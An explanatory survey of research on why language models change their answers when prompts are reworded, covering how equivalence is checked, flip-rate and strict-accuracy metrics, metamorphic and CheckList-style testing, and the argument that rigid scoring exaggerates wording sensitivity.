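# Why language models change their answers when a prompt is reworded

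## What counts as the same question, and how changed answers are counted

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, the text it is given. Models sometimes answer a request correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that researchers often use to test models. The task is to find the total thickness of four books. The first is 31 mm thick, the second 50 mm, the third 5 mm less than the second, and the fourth twice as thick as the first. Phi-4, a Microsoft model from 2024, correctly answered 188 mm, and did so again when the request opened with "Would you be so kind as to calculate". When another version split the problem into smaller questions that ended with the total, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information.

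A rewording is a new phrasing of a prompt, intended to ask for the same thing. A flip is a change in the answer, or in whether the answer is right, between two wordings of one item. Researchers disagree about why flips happen. Some think models follow the wording of a prompt more closely than its meaning. Others say scoring methods exaggerate the changes, for instance by marking a right answer wrong because of its form. Still others argue that many rewordings alter the question, so the answer should change. Much of the change may also be chance, since a model can answer the identical prompt differently on a second run. Most published tests used models that have since been replaced, which limits how well their results apply to systems in use in late 2026.

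### Which part of the prompt changes

Test prompts usually combine a task instruction, which is the same for every item in a test, with question text specific to one item. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) kept the items fixed and reworded the instruction, treating it as a template with a gap for each item. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large, a Google model from 2022, by 28 percent on average, and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 percent. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) used two commercial models to reword only the question of each multiple-choice item, and gave them the answer options and the right answer so that the new question would still fit.

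Typing errors and changes to punctuation or the order of the answer options are outside this report's subject because they don't put the request in other words, though they can also change answers. Some studies use broader categories. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) groups writing "diabetees" for "diabetes" or "five mg" for "5 mg" with using a synonym. Thakur and colleagues apply 32 kinds of change. These include changes in politeness and switches between active and passive voice, but also altered whitespace, ten occupational framings (in one, the books in a problem become a display in an artist's studio) and, for long problems, the removal of content. Their totals therefore include much besides rewording.

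### When two wordings ask the same thing

A rewording is equivalent if it has passed a check, by people or by a stated procedure, that it asks for the same thing as the original prompt. Meaning drift is an unintended change in what the prompt asks, introduced by rewording. How much drift a study misses depends on how strict a question its checkers answer, which varies between studies.

Thakur and colleagues had a model decide whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer from the new version alone. This check keeps the answer key valid but does not guarantee that the question is the same, since "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics?" also share an answer. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) sets a narrower condition, instructing a rewriting model to keep the same truth conditions and introduce no new sub-questions. The version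 of the book problem that Phi-4 failed to solve passed Thakur and colleagues' check but would fail this narrower condition. The abridged form they print also asks how much thinner the third book is than the second, which the original states as a fact. If the full version left out the 5 mm, Phi-4 was right to say that it had too little information.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is stricter still, requiring that the two questions be interchangeable, carry the same assumptions and allow the same answers. Task instructions have no single answer, so they need a different test. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which concerns models that grade other models' output, three annotators rated whether the two instructions in each pair required the same evaluation task. Even careful rewriting can shift the emphasis. Alkaeed lists "It was the nurse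 who administered the drug" as a harmless version of "The nurse administered the drug", while noting that it changes the focus. Some researchers doubt that exact equivalence exists.

### How researchers make and check rewordings

Writing rewordings by hand gives researchers the most control but produces the fewest examples. Templates take less work, because a researcher writes "What is the capital of X?" and "Which city is X's capital?" once, then fills in every country. A program can also swap words using a dictionary, as Alkaeed did with medical terms. Replacing "fever" with "pyrexia" kept the meaning, but replacing "auscultation" with "stethoscope" changed the act of listening to the chest into the instrument used for it.

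Most recent studies have a language model do the rewriting. Mizrahi and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo in three ways. They asked it to rephrase an existing instruction, had it describe the task and then write instructions from the description, and split that second procedure into separate calls with examples of the task added. An annotator read every rewording and judged about 90 percent valid for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and 84 percent valid for the harder BIG-bench Hard. A second annotator read 375 of them. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for LMENTRY and 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard, although this statistic can be low even when annotators usually agree if nearly all the cases fall into one category.

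Rewordings that stay close to the original question are likely to keep its meaning, but they test very little. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both meaning and variety in rewordings of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, kept the meaning in 98.7 percent of its rewordings, but they were close to copies, scoring 0.48 for variety. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for variety but kept the meaning in only 64.7 percent. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both measures (96.4 percent and 0.88), though it was also the model used to judge whether the meaning had survived, including in its own rewordings.

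Apart from human readers, three kinds of check are common:

- Embedding similarity. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers and measures how close the two lists are. Alkaeed relied on this method. It detects relatedness, and "auscultation" and "stethoscope" are certainly related.
- Two-way entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A classifier tests the step from original to rewording and the step back. An added condition, such as a year, breaks one of the two directions.
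- A model judge. The term usually means a language model that decides whether an answer is right, but researchers also use one to decide whether two questions are equivalent.

Faghih and colleagues combined several of these. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, following hints about structure or tone, and the researchers discarded any that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged equivalence, and a separate classifier tested entailment in both directions. Five human annotators agreed with the outcome on 92 to 98 percent of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. One weakness is that the same model wrote and judged the rewordings. When the researchers required a second judge to agree, human agreement on GSM8K rose from 92.4 to about 97.7 percent. A later study, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5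 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges. Thakur and colleagues tried different models as writer, validator and judge and got similar rankings of the models under test, but did not compare their validator with human readers.

### Counting changed answers

Suppose a test has N items, each in an original wording (number 0) and k rewordings. Let c_ij be 1 if the model answers item i rightly under wording j, and 0 if it does not. Average accuracy is the share of right answers over the whole test, and for wording j it is

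$$A_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_{ij}$$

Researchers report this for the original wording, for each rewording, or as the mean over all of them. The spread across wordings is the highest of these values minus the lowest:

$$\text{Spread} = \max_j A_j - \min_j A_j$$

The flip rate for one rewording is the share of items on which it and the original part company:

$$F_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} |c_{ij} - c_{i0}|$$

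Strict accuracy is the share of items that the model answers rightly under every wording tried, and any-wording accuracy is the share that it answers rightly under at least one:

$$\text{Strict} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j c_{ij} \qquad \text{Any} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j c_{ij}$$

Suppose a model correctly answers six of ten questions in their original wording. After the questions are reworded, it gets two of those six wrong but answers two of the other four correctly. Its accuracy is still 60%, even though at least four of its answers have changed.

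| | Questions 1–4 | Questions 5–6 | Questions 7–8 | Questions 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Rewording | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Average accuracy is 60 percent both times, so the spread is zero, yet four of the ten items flipped, a rate of 40 percent. Strict accuracy is 40 percent (questions 1 to 4) and any-wording accuracy is 80 percent (questions 1 to 8). Thakur and colleagues get the same two figures by counting gains and losses over all N items. Any-wording accuracy is the original accuracy plus the gains (60 + 20), and strict accuracy is the original accuracy minus the losses (60 − 20). Flips that average accuracy doesn't show also occur in practice. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that a model that answers questions about medical images reached 78.7 percent accuracy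 on one collection of chest X-rays while flipping on 74 percent of its predictions.

Published flip rates are hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. Yu and colleagues count failures only among the questions that the model first answered correctly. On the ten questions, that gives two out of six, or 33 percent, and leaves out the two gains. When each question has several rewordings, researchers must also choose between counting per question and counting per pair of wordings. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a question with four rewordings, one of which flips the answer. The rate is 100 percent per question but 25 percent per pair. The two methods can still rank models alike. *PSF-Med* (2026), which uses the rate per question, compared it with the share of all pairs that disagree on 500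 questions and found a correlation of 0.94 and the same order of models.

The number of wordings matters even more for strict accuracy. If a_i is the share of all reasonable wordings under which a model answers item i rightly, then the formulas that Faghih and colleagues give for k wordings drawn at random are

$$\text{Strict}_k = \text{mean of } a_i^k \qquad \text{Any}_k = \text{mean of } 1-(1-a_i)^k$$

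An item with a share of 0.9 has a 59 percent chance of being answered correctly in all of five wordings, and a 12 percent chance in all of twenty. Thakur and colleagues tried about 20 rewordings per problem on average, and as many as 92. On their GSM8K problems, Phi-4 had an accuracy of 93.4 percent, a strict accuracy of 38.2 percent and an any-wording accuracy of 99.2 percent. The chance of including a faulty rewording also grows with the number of rewordings. If 3 in 100 accepted rewordings had drifted in meaning, at random, 46 percent of the problems with twenty rewordings would contain at least one that asked something else. A strict accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of wordings and how well they were checked.

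How researchers choose the rewordings also affects the result. Yu and colleagues reworded simple factual questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly. GPT-5 failed 9.8 percent of them when it saw one rewording of each, and 25.3 percent when it saw five and a wrong answer to any of them counted as a failure. Neither figure applies to ordinary rewording, because Yu and colleagues had trained the rewriting model to find versions that cause errors.

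Spread works best for task instructions, because each wording is used for every item. When individual questions are reworded, the third rewording of one question has nothing to do with the third rewording of the next. In one variant of spread, Mizrahi and colleagues measure how many standard deviations the score under the original instruction lies from the average over all wordings. For Alpaca-13B, a model from 2023, the original score was more than one standard deviation above the average in 7 of 10 LMENTRY tasks, so it overstated how well the model typically did on them. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, multiplies the best score by one minus the difference between best and average, so a model does well if its best score is high and its average is close to it. A model with a best score of 0.80 and an average of 0.60 would get 0.80 × (1 − 0.20), or 0.64.

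### Sensitivity and consistency

All the measures that rest on c_ij require an answer key. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a pair of measures for classification tasks, where the model must put each item into one of C classes, and one of the pair works without a key. They had models write rewordings of the task instruction, 30 wordings in all, and recorded how often each class came up for each item. Write p(y) for the share of wordings under which the item x landed in class y. The sensitivity of the item is

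$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y} p(y)\ln p(y)$$

An item's sensitivity is the entropy of its labels across wordings, scaled to run from 0 (the same label under every wording) to 1 (labels spread evenly over all classes). With six classes, an item that gets one label under 15 wordings and a different label under the other 15 has a sensitivity of ln 2 / ln 6, or about 0.39.

Consistency compares two items x and x′ that belong to the same class:

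$$C(x,x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |p(y) - p'(y)|$$

The score for a pair of items is 1 when their labels are distributed in the same way over the wordings and 0 when they share no label. The score for a class is the mean over all its pairs. The researcher does need to know the true classes to calculate this score.

Errica and colleagues show what sensitivity adds to accuracy using TREC, a set of questions that the model must sort by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. Llama-3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, classified "When did the Hindenberg crash?" correctly under 17 of the 30 wordings, and the item's sensitivity was 0.67. The ten most sensitive items were all about dates. When the researchers added a sentence to the instruction saying that questions about dates count as numbers, correct classifications of those ten items rose from 152 to 259 out of 300.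 Accuracy alone would have shown some errors on these items, but not that the errors depended on the wording. The researchers also didn't need an answer key to find the sensitive items.

The repair also suggests that the original instruction was ambiguous, since it never said whether a date is a number. A careful person might have hesitated too. A question is ambiguous if competent readers can take it in more than one way. Brittleness means that a model's answers flip under equivalent rewordings of a question that has only one reading. Either can cause high sensitivity.

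Low sensitivity doesn't mean that the answers are correct, since an item that gets the same wrong label every time scores zero. Consistency helps with such cases by showing which items of a class are misclassified together. In TREC, it identified a small group that included "What color is indigo?", which Llama-3 had misclassified under all 30 wordings. After the researchers specified that colours count as entities, Llama-3 classified the question correctly under all 30. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) once the researchers excluded cases with a sensitivity below 0.05. Neither measure works for open-ended answers in its present form.

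### Decoding, scoring and training

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every candidate. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer. In practice, answers can still differ when the identical prompt runs again, which is called repeat variation. When Faghih and colleagues reran identical prompts with greedy decoding, whether the answer was right differed in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases, because the software that runs the models does not behave identically each time. Thakur and colleagues also used greedy decoding, but were slightly too confident in taking it to rule out repeat variation.

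Some multiple-choice tests use log-likelihood scoring instead of having the model write an answer. The researcher computes the probability the model assigns to each option's text as a continuation of the question, by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities, and counts the option with the highest total as the model's choice. The result depends on how the options are phrased as well as on the question. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, therefore score each option by the rewording to which the model assigns the highest probability. This change raised the totals of right and wrong options by similar amounts.

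Log-likelihood scoring is convenient for models that have only been pretrained, which means they have learned to continue text from a very large collection. Such a model may follow a question with another question instead of answering it. Instruction tuning further trains a model on examples of requests and suitable responses, so that it replies. All 16 models in Mizrahi and colleagues' main evaluation were instruction-tuned, but three of the four large models that Janeiro and colleagues tested as a check on their method were not.

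## The view that models follow wording rather than meaning

A person who understands a question can usually answer it however it is worded. Someone who sees bananas in a basket will give the same answer to "What is in the basket?" and "What is contained in the basket?". If a model's answer differs between the two, some researchers conclude that the model is responding to the wording rather than the meaning. On this view, the model relies on surface cues. These are features of the text, such as a particular word or an overlap with a nearby sentence, that often accompany the right answer but do not make it right.

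The argument has four premises:

- The two wordings ask for the same thing.
- The model's answers differ in substance, and not only in form.
- The change in wording caused the difference.
- A system that grasps a question gives the same answer to every wording of it.

Some researchers think that rewording a prompt changes what it asks. Others think that the answers are the same in substance and that scoring methods make them appear different. Still others think that the answers differ by chance, not because of the wording.

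The premise that understanding a question brings consistent answers is also open to doubt. A person can understand two versions of a sum and still make a slip in one of them. Faghih and colleagues found that models that fail on one wording often succeed on another, and took this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but does not retrieve it consistently. That is a different fault from not understanding the question, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that models follow wording rather than meaning. Changes that follow a pattern are better evidence. If a model tends to go wrong when a question begins with "Which", neither an occasional slip nor chance explains it well.

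### Testing without an answer key

Software testers used this kind of reasoning before language researchers did, because they often have no list of correct outputs to check a program against. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 still knows that it equals the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that gives clearly different values for the two has a fault. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's outputs must relate, and metamorphic testing is the search for cases that break it. According to *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020), testers applied the method to compilers and scientific libraries, and researchers later extended it to AI software, including autonomous cars and search engines.

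Translation was an obvious candidate because a sentence has many correct translations and people have to write reference translations by hand. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) credits Pesu and colleagues with the first metamorphic test of translation that needed neither reference translations nor human help. He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, then based a test on the observation that similar sentences usually have translations with similar structures. Their program hid one noun or adjective in an English sentence and used BERT, a language model from Google, to suggest replacements. It sent every version to a translation service and reported the translations whose grammatical structure differed from that of the original sentence's translation by more than a set amount.

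Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and did so again when "cute" replaced "smart", but when the word was "tall", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall". Starting from 200 sentences, the researchers found 64 cases with translation errors in Google Translate and 70 in Bing Microsoft Translator. When the program reported only the most divergent version of each sentence, about 70 percent of its reports were real errors.

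These swaps keep the grammar but change the meaning, since "smart" and "tall" mean different things, so they are not rewordings. The expectation that the translation will keep its structure is only a rule of thumb. He and colleagues compared grammatical structures because a harmless difference, such as moving "on Friday" from the start of a translated sentence to the end, looks very large letter by letter. Anyone who compares two answers from a language model also has to separate changes in form from changes in content.

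### Searching for rewordings that cause errors

Another line of work began with pictures. Researchers had found that changes too small for people to see could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Sentences allow no such invisible change, since one added word such as "not" can reverse the meaning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked instead for changes that keep the meaning and still alter the answer. (NLP stands for natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers.)

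They made rewordings by machine translation. A sentence went from English into Portuguese and French and came back in slightly different words. For a sentence x and a candidate x′, let P(x′|x) be the probability that this round trip turns x into x′. A sentence with many good rewordings spreads the probability thinly among them, so the researchers divided by the probability of getting the original back:

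$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x'|x)}{P(x|x)}\right)$$

A candidate counted as equivalent if it scored at least 0.0008, a threshold based on crowd workers' judgements. The program went through the candidates until the model's answer changed or a candidate scored below the threshold.

The researchers tried this on 100 correctly answered items from each of two tasks, answering multiple-choice questions about images and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Crowd workers picked the closest match from the program's five best candidates, and other workers rated whether it meant the same as the original. Together, the program and the workers found a rewording that kept the meaning and flipped the answer in 45 percent of comparisons for image questions and 33 percent for reviews. These figures measure how often a search can find such a rewording, not how often a user would happen to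 write one.

Ribeiro and colleagues then turned single flips into search-and-replace rules, such as "What is" to "What's". They kept the rules that preserved meaning at least 90 percent of the time by their own score, and chose a set that covered many different errors. Most rules flipped 1 to 4 percent of a model's correct answers. For image questions, changing "What" to "Which" before a noun flipped 3.9 percent, and changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2 percent. In one case, the spelling change switched the model's answer about a tray from pink to green.

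Twenty-six people with at least a graduate course in the field judged 20 rules for each task. The rules they accepted, up to ten per person, together flipped 14.2 percent of right answers about images and 10.9 percent of those about reviews. Rules they wrote themselves flipped only about 3 percent. But on average they accepted only 8.7 of the 20 rules for image questions, so more than half had passed the automatic check without keeping the meaning. One rejected rule turned "What is on?" into "What is in?". Some accepted rules kept the meaning only as far as the task required. Changing "is" to "was" had the largest effect among the published review rules, 4 percent, and it alters the statement but not the reviewer's opinion.

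The causes that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed fit the view well. The image model had trained on questions that began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How", but never "Which". They thought the errors with "colour" probably came from an American bias in the data. When they applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained the models, the error rate on items altered by those rules fell from 12.6 percent to 1.4 percent for images and 3.4 percent for reviews. Accuracy on the ordinary tests barely changed. Because the retrained models were tested on the same rules used in their retraining, the improvement does not show that they would handle other rewordings.

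### Predicting the error, and not looking for one

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of the passage. Earlier work suggested that models trained on SQuAD picked a phrase of the right type, such as a year, that was close to words from the question. To test this, Gan and Ng rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appeared near a wrong answer of the right type.

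According to one passage, episodes of *Doctor Who* "have been televised since 1963" and filming for high-definition television began in 2009. A model answered 2009 when asked in what year the programme began being shown in HDTV. When the question was reworded to ask since what year the programme had been "televised in HDTV", the model answered 1963.

Gan and Ng also made a larger set without using the models under test. They gave a rewriting network each question, along with a suggested word or phrase from a database of equivalents. Two crowd workers rated each of 3,000 results, and in 78.1 percent of the ratings the worker judged that the meaning was the same. Gan and Ng kept a rewording only if both workers judged that it had the same meaning, and used at most one for each original question, which left 1,062. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the model's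 answer and the right one, out of 100.

| Model | 1,062 questions, original | 1,062 questions, reworded | 56 questions, original | 56 questions, reworded to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

Rewordings made without regard to the models lowered scores by 2 to 3 points, while those written to mislead lowered them by 26 to 43. The larger drop doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into trouble, and Gan and Ng describe no outside check of the 56 questions. It is still the better evidence for the view, because they used a guess about how the models worked to choose words that should cause errors. Borrowed words would not lower scores this much by chance. However, Gan and Ng don't report how often the models chose the wrong answer that the borrowed words pointed to,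 which would have settled the matter more firmly. Retraining with 25,000 extra machine-made rewordings raised BERT's score on the 56 questions to 73.85, still well below its score on the originals.

For the largest of these early collections, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, had crowd workers write three new versions of each of 40,504 questions, each about a different image. A leading model of the time gave a different answer to each of four versions of a question about a basket: banana, remote, paper and pizza.

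To measure consistency, Shah and colleagues defined a consensus score. They took every possible group of k wordings of a question and counted the share of groups in which the model answered all k rightly. If it answers m of a question's n wordings rightly, the score is

$$CS(k) = \binom{m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that is right on three of four wordings scores 0.75 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2, 0.25 for k = 3 and 0 for k = 4. The average score at k = 4 is strict accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right in all four wordings, although Shah and colleagues counted an answer as right if it earned any credit. At k = 4, Pythia, which had won a 2018 competition on the task, scored 39.49 percent, and MUTAN, an older system, scored 32.76 percent. MUTAN's ordinary accuracy fell from 59.08 percent on the original questions to 46.87 percent on the reworded ones.

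Shah and colleagues saw these drops as support for their belief that such models did not understand language "enough". But part of the drop probably occurred because some rewordings changed the question's meaning. The workers saw the right answer and had to write a question that would keep it, which they could do without asking the same thing. For example, "Does this harbor cater to luxury yachts or fishing boats?" became "Are there more yachts or fishing boats?", though a harbour meant for yachts can hold more fishing boats on a given day. A second group of workers, who checked for changes in intent and bad grammar, rejected only about 1 percent of the new versions.

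### The system that always answers "yes"

A system that answers "yes" to every question would pass any test that only looks for changed answers, without understanding anything. Measuring strict accuracy helps, because the system fails wherever the right answer is "no", but it helps little if most of the right answers are "yes". Changed answers can therefore be stronger evidence against understanding than consistent answers are for it.

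*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that includes two kinds of test adapted from metamorphic testing. In an invariance test, the researcher changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer. The model fails if its prediction changes and the predicted probability shifts by more than 0.1. In a directional test, the researcher makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the model rate the tweet as more positive.

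CheckList applied both kinds of test to commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text. Replacing one place name with another changed 20.8 percent of the predictions from Google's service, 14.8 percent of Amazon's and 7.0 percent of Microsoft's. Adding a negative phrase to tweets made Google's service rate them more positively in 34.6 percent of cases. Many of the invariance tests don't reword the text but make other changes, such as replacing names or adding random web addresses and typing errors.

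A second task, closer to the subject, uses Quora Question Pairs, a collection of paired questions from the website Quora. The model must decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, were both about 91 percent accurate on this task. The table shows how often they failed some of CheckList's tests.

| What the researchers did | Right response | BERT failed | RoBERTa failed |
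|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a name in both questions | Keep the same verdict | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Changed a name in one question only | Call them different | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| Paired active and passive questions with one meaning | Call them the same | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| Paired active and passive questions with different meanings | Call them different | 97.4% | 100.0% |

Both models failed about three times as often when a new name should have made the questions different as when it should have had no effect. The 0.1 margin, which makes invariance tests easier to pass, may account for part of that gap. The invariance test alone would have made the models look better than they were. The results on active and passive pairs were worse. RoBERTa nearly always treated "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" as different questions, and always treated "Does Danielle support Alyssa?"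 and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as the same one.

A system can also pass a directional test by relying on surface cues. A program that only counts rude words will lower its rating when "You are lame." appears. The most informative pairs either differ greatly in wording but should get the same answer, or differ slightly but should get different answers. "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" differs from "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" by a single word. BERT wrongly called 98.0 percent of such pairs the same, and RoBERTa 34.4 percent. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* describes a similar method for translation, called PatInv, which treats it as a sign of error when two sentences with different meanings get the same translation.

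### From single-task systems to language models

Researchers working on large language models kept the requirement of invariance almost unchanged. Faghih and colleagues trace it to CheckList and cite Gan and Ng among the early evidence that models violate it. Other researchers applied it to factual statements in a collection called ParaRel, and Lunardi and colleagues applied it to benchmark questions. Webson and Pavlick gave models misleading task instructions, which should have changed the models' behavior.

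Some of the findings also carried over. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, on rewordings they had not selected for causing errors. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. But for up to 23 percent of questions, the verdict on the answer to the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all wordings.

The explanations carry over less easily to large language models. The systems of 2018 to 2020 were each trained on one task, often with a single collection of questions. A model that has never seen a question begin with "Which" may well fail on one, but a large language model has seen "Which" and "colour" many times in training. If its answer changes when these words are swapped in, there must be another reason, perhaps how often the particular question appeared in each wording.

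The sizes of the effects don't transfer to ordinary rewordings either, because Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin kept rewordings that caused errors, and Gan and Ng wrote their 56 questions to cause them. The same caution applies to the failure rates that Yu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.

The older systems made two of the premises easier to defend. Most of them chose a label, an option or a stretch of text, so researchers could compare two answers with little room for dispute. They also took the highest-scoring choice instead of drawing one at random, so variation between runs of the same prompt was hardly a concern. With a large language model, researchers have to rule out both that variation and differences in how an answer is phrased before they can treat changed answers as evidence that the model follows wording rather than meaning.

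## The view that scoring exaggerates the problem

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording found in earlier studies, including one by Mizrahi and colleagues, comes from scoring programs that mark right answers wrong because of their form. The reported sensitivity puzzled them because developers train instruction-tuned models on tasks phrased in many ways, so one more phrasing shouldn't make much difference.

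### How a rigid scorer rejects a right answer

NarrativeQA is a set of questions about novels and film scripts. The usual scorer ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, then measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one of the two words matches, so the answer gets an F1 score of 0.5. The wrong answer "40 years" would get the same score. A reworded instruction that leads the model to spell out numbers instead of using digits would therefore halve its score on this question, even though the answer means the same thing.

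Log-likelihood scoring can also go wrong when the prompt specifies how the reply should begin. One of Hua and colleagues' templates for multiple-choice questions tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so the first word is likely to be "I". If the scorer compares the probabilities of the options immediately after the prompt, it is comparing replies that don't follow this instruction. The most probable one may have little to do with the answer the model would go on to write.

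### Two ways of scoring the same models

Hua and colleagues tested four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), all from 2024 or early 2025. Three of their six benchmarks are multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond. The other three require written answers: NarrativeQA, MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The multiple-choice tests shared 12 prompt templates, and each of the other benchmarks had 12 of its own.

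The researchers scored the answers in two ways. First, they used each benchmark's usual method: log-likelihood for multiple choice, word overlap for NarrativeQA, and extraction of the marked final answer for MATH. SimpleQA has no such method. Second, they gave a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and had it decide whether the two answers matched. They instructed it to ignore any explanation and consider only the final answer.

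On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 templates fell from 0.28 under log-likelihood scoring to 0.005 under the model judge. With log-likelihood scoring, accuracy was 0.90 under the best template and 0.25 under the worst, the same as guessing among four options. With the judge, accuracy averaged 0.90 across all templates, so the low scores came from the scoring method.

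Hua and colleagues also write that Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge varied by 0.17, which cannot be right if the standard deviation is 0.005. Twelve values with a range of 0.17 have a standard deviation of at least 0.17/√24, or 0.035, which occurs when ten of them lie midway between the extremes. The range is probably the mistake, because their detailed results give a standard deviation of 0.0046 with one judge and 0.0048 with another. A range of 0.017 would be consistent with those figures.

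They also checked whether different templates put the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 for identical orders, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With K models, and d_k as the difference between model k's ranks under two templates, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

The table gives the average over all pairs of templates. The last column comes from a separate check by human annotators.

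| Benchmark | Rank correlation, customary scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

For the multiple-choice tests, both correlations cover only the four open models. With all seven models, the judge's figures rise to 0.95, 0.94 and 0.90, partly because a change in order affects the correlation less when there are more models. Swapping two neighbouring models lowers a perfect correlation to 0.80 among four models, but only to 0.96 among seven. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models also scored well above the open ones, which keeps the order steadier. Even under the judge, the order of the four open models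 on GPQA depended heavily on the template. For NarrativeQA, Hua and colleagues report the correlation under customary scoring as 0.40 in their text and 0.59 in their table, but the judge's correlation is higher than either.

MATH shows that a program can score as consistently as a model judge. Its scorer simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal, so it accepts correct answers written in different forms.

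Two older models gave a similar result. The standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 0.141 to 0.018 when the judge scored its answers, and its average accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.56. Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to templates was mostly an artifact of scoring, even in older models.

### Steady averages and changing answers

Their templates vary the task instruction and the answer format but keep the question text the same, so the results don't show how models respond to a reworded question. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) reworded questions from ARC and tested two open models with 7 billion parameters. Both models' accuracy fell, even though the procedure enforced a multiple-choice answer format.

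The human annotation in Hua and colleagues' study also limits what they can claim about instructions. Three students checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using Gemma-2's answers for the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1-mini's for the rest. On 73 percent of the questions, the answer was right under every template or wrong under every template, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But on the other 27 percent, the choice of template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, this happened on 48 percent of the questions.

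A small standard deviation doesn't rule this out. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 140 of them (14 percent, as on ARC-Challenge) come out right or wrong at random under each new template, while the rest never change. The standard deviation of accuracy across templates would be √(140 × 0.25)/1000, or about 0.006, which is close to the 0.005 that Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma-2. Faghih and colleagues similarly found that averages stayed steady while individual verdicts changed when they reworded questions.

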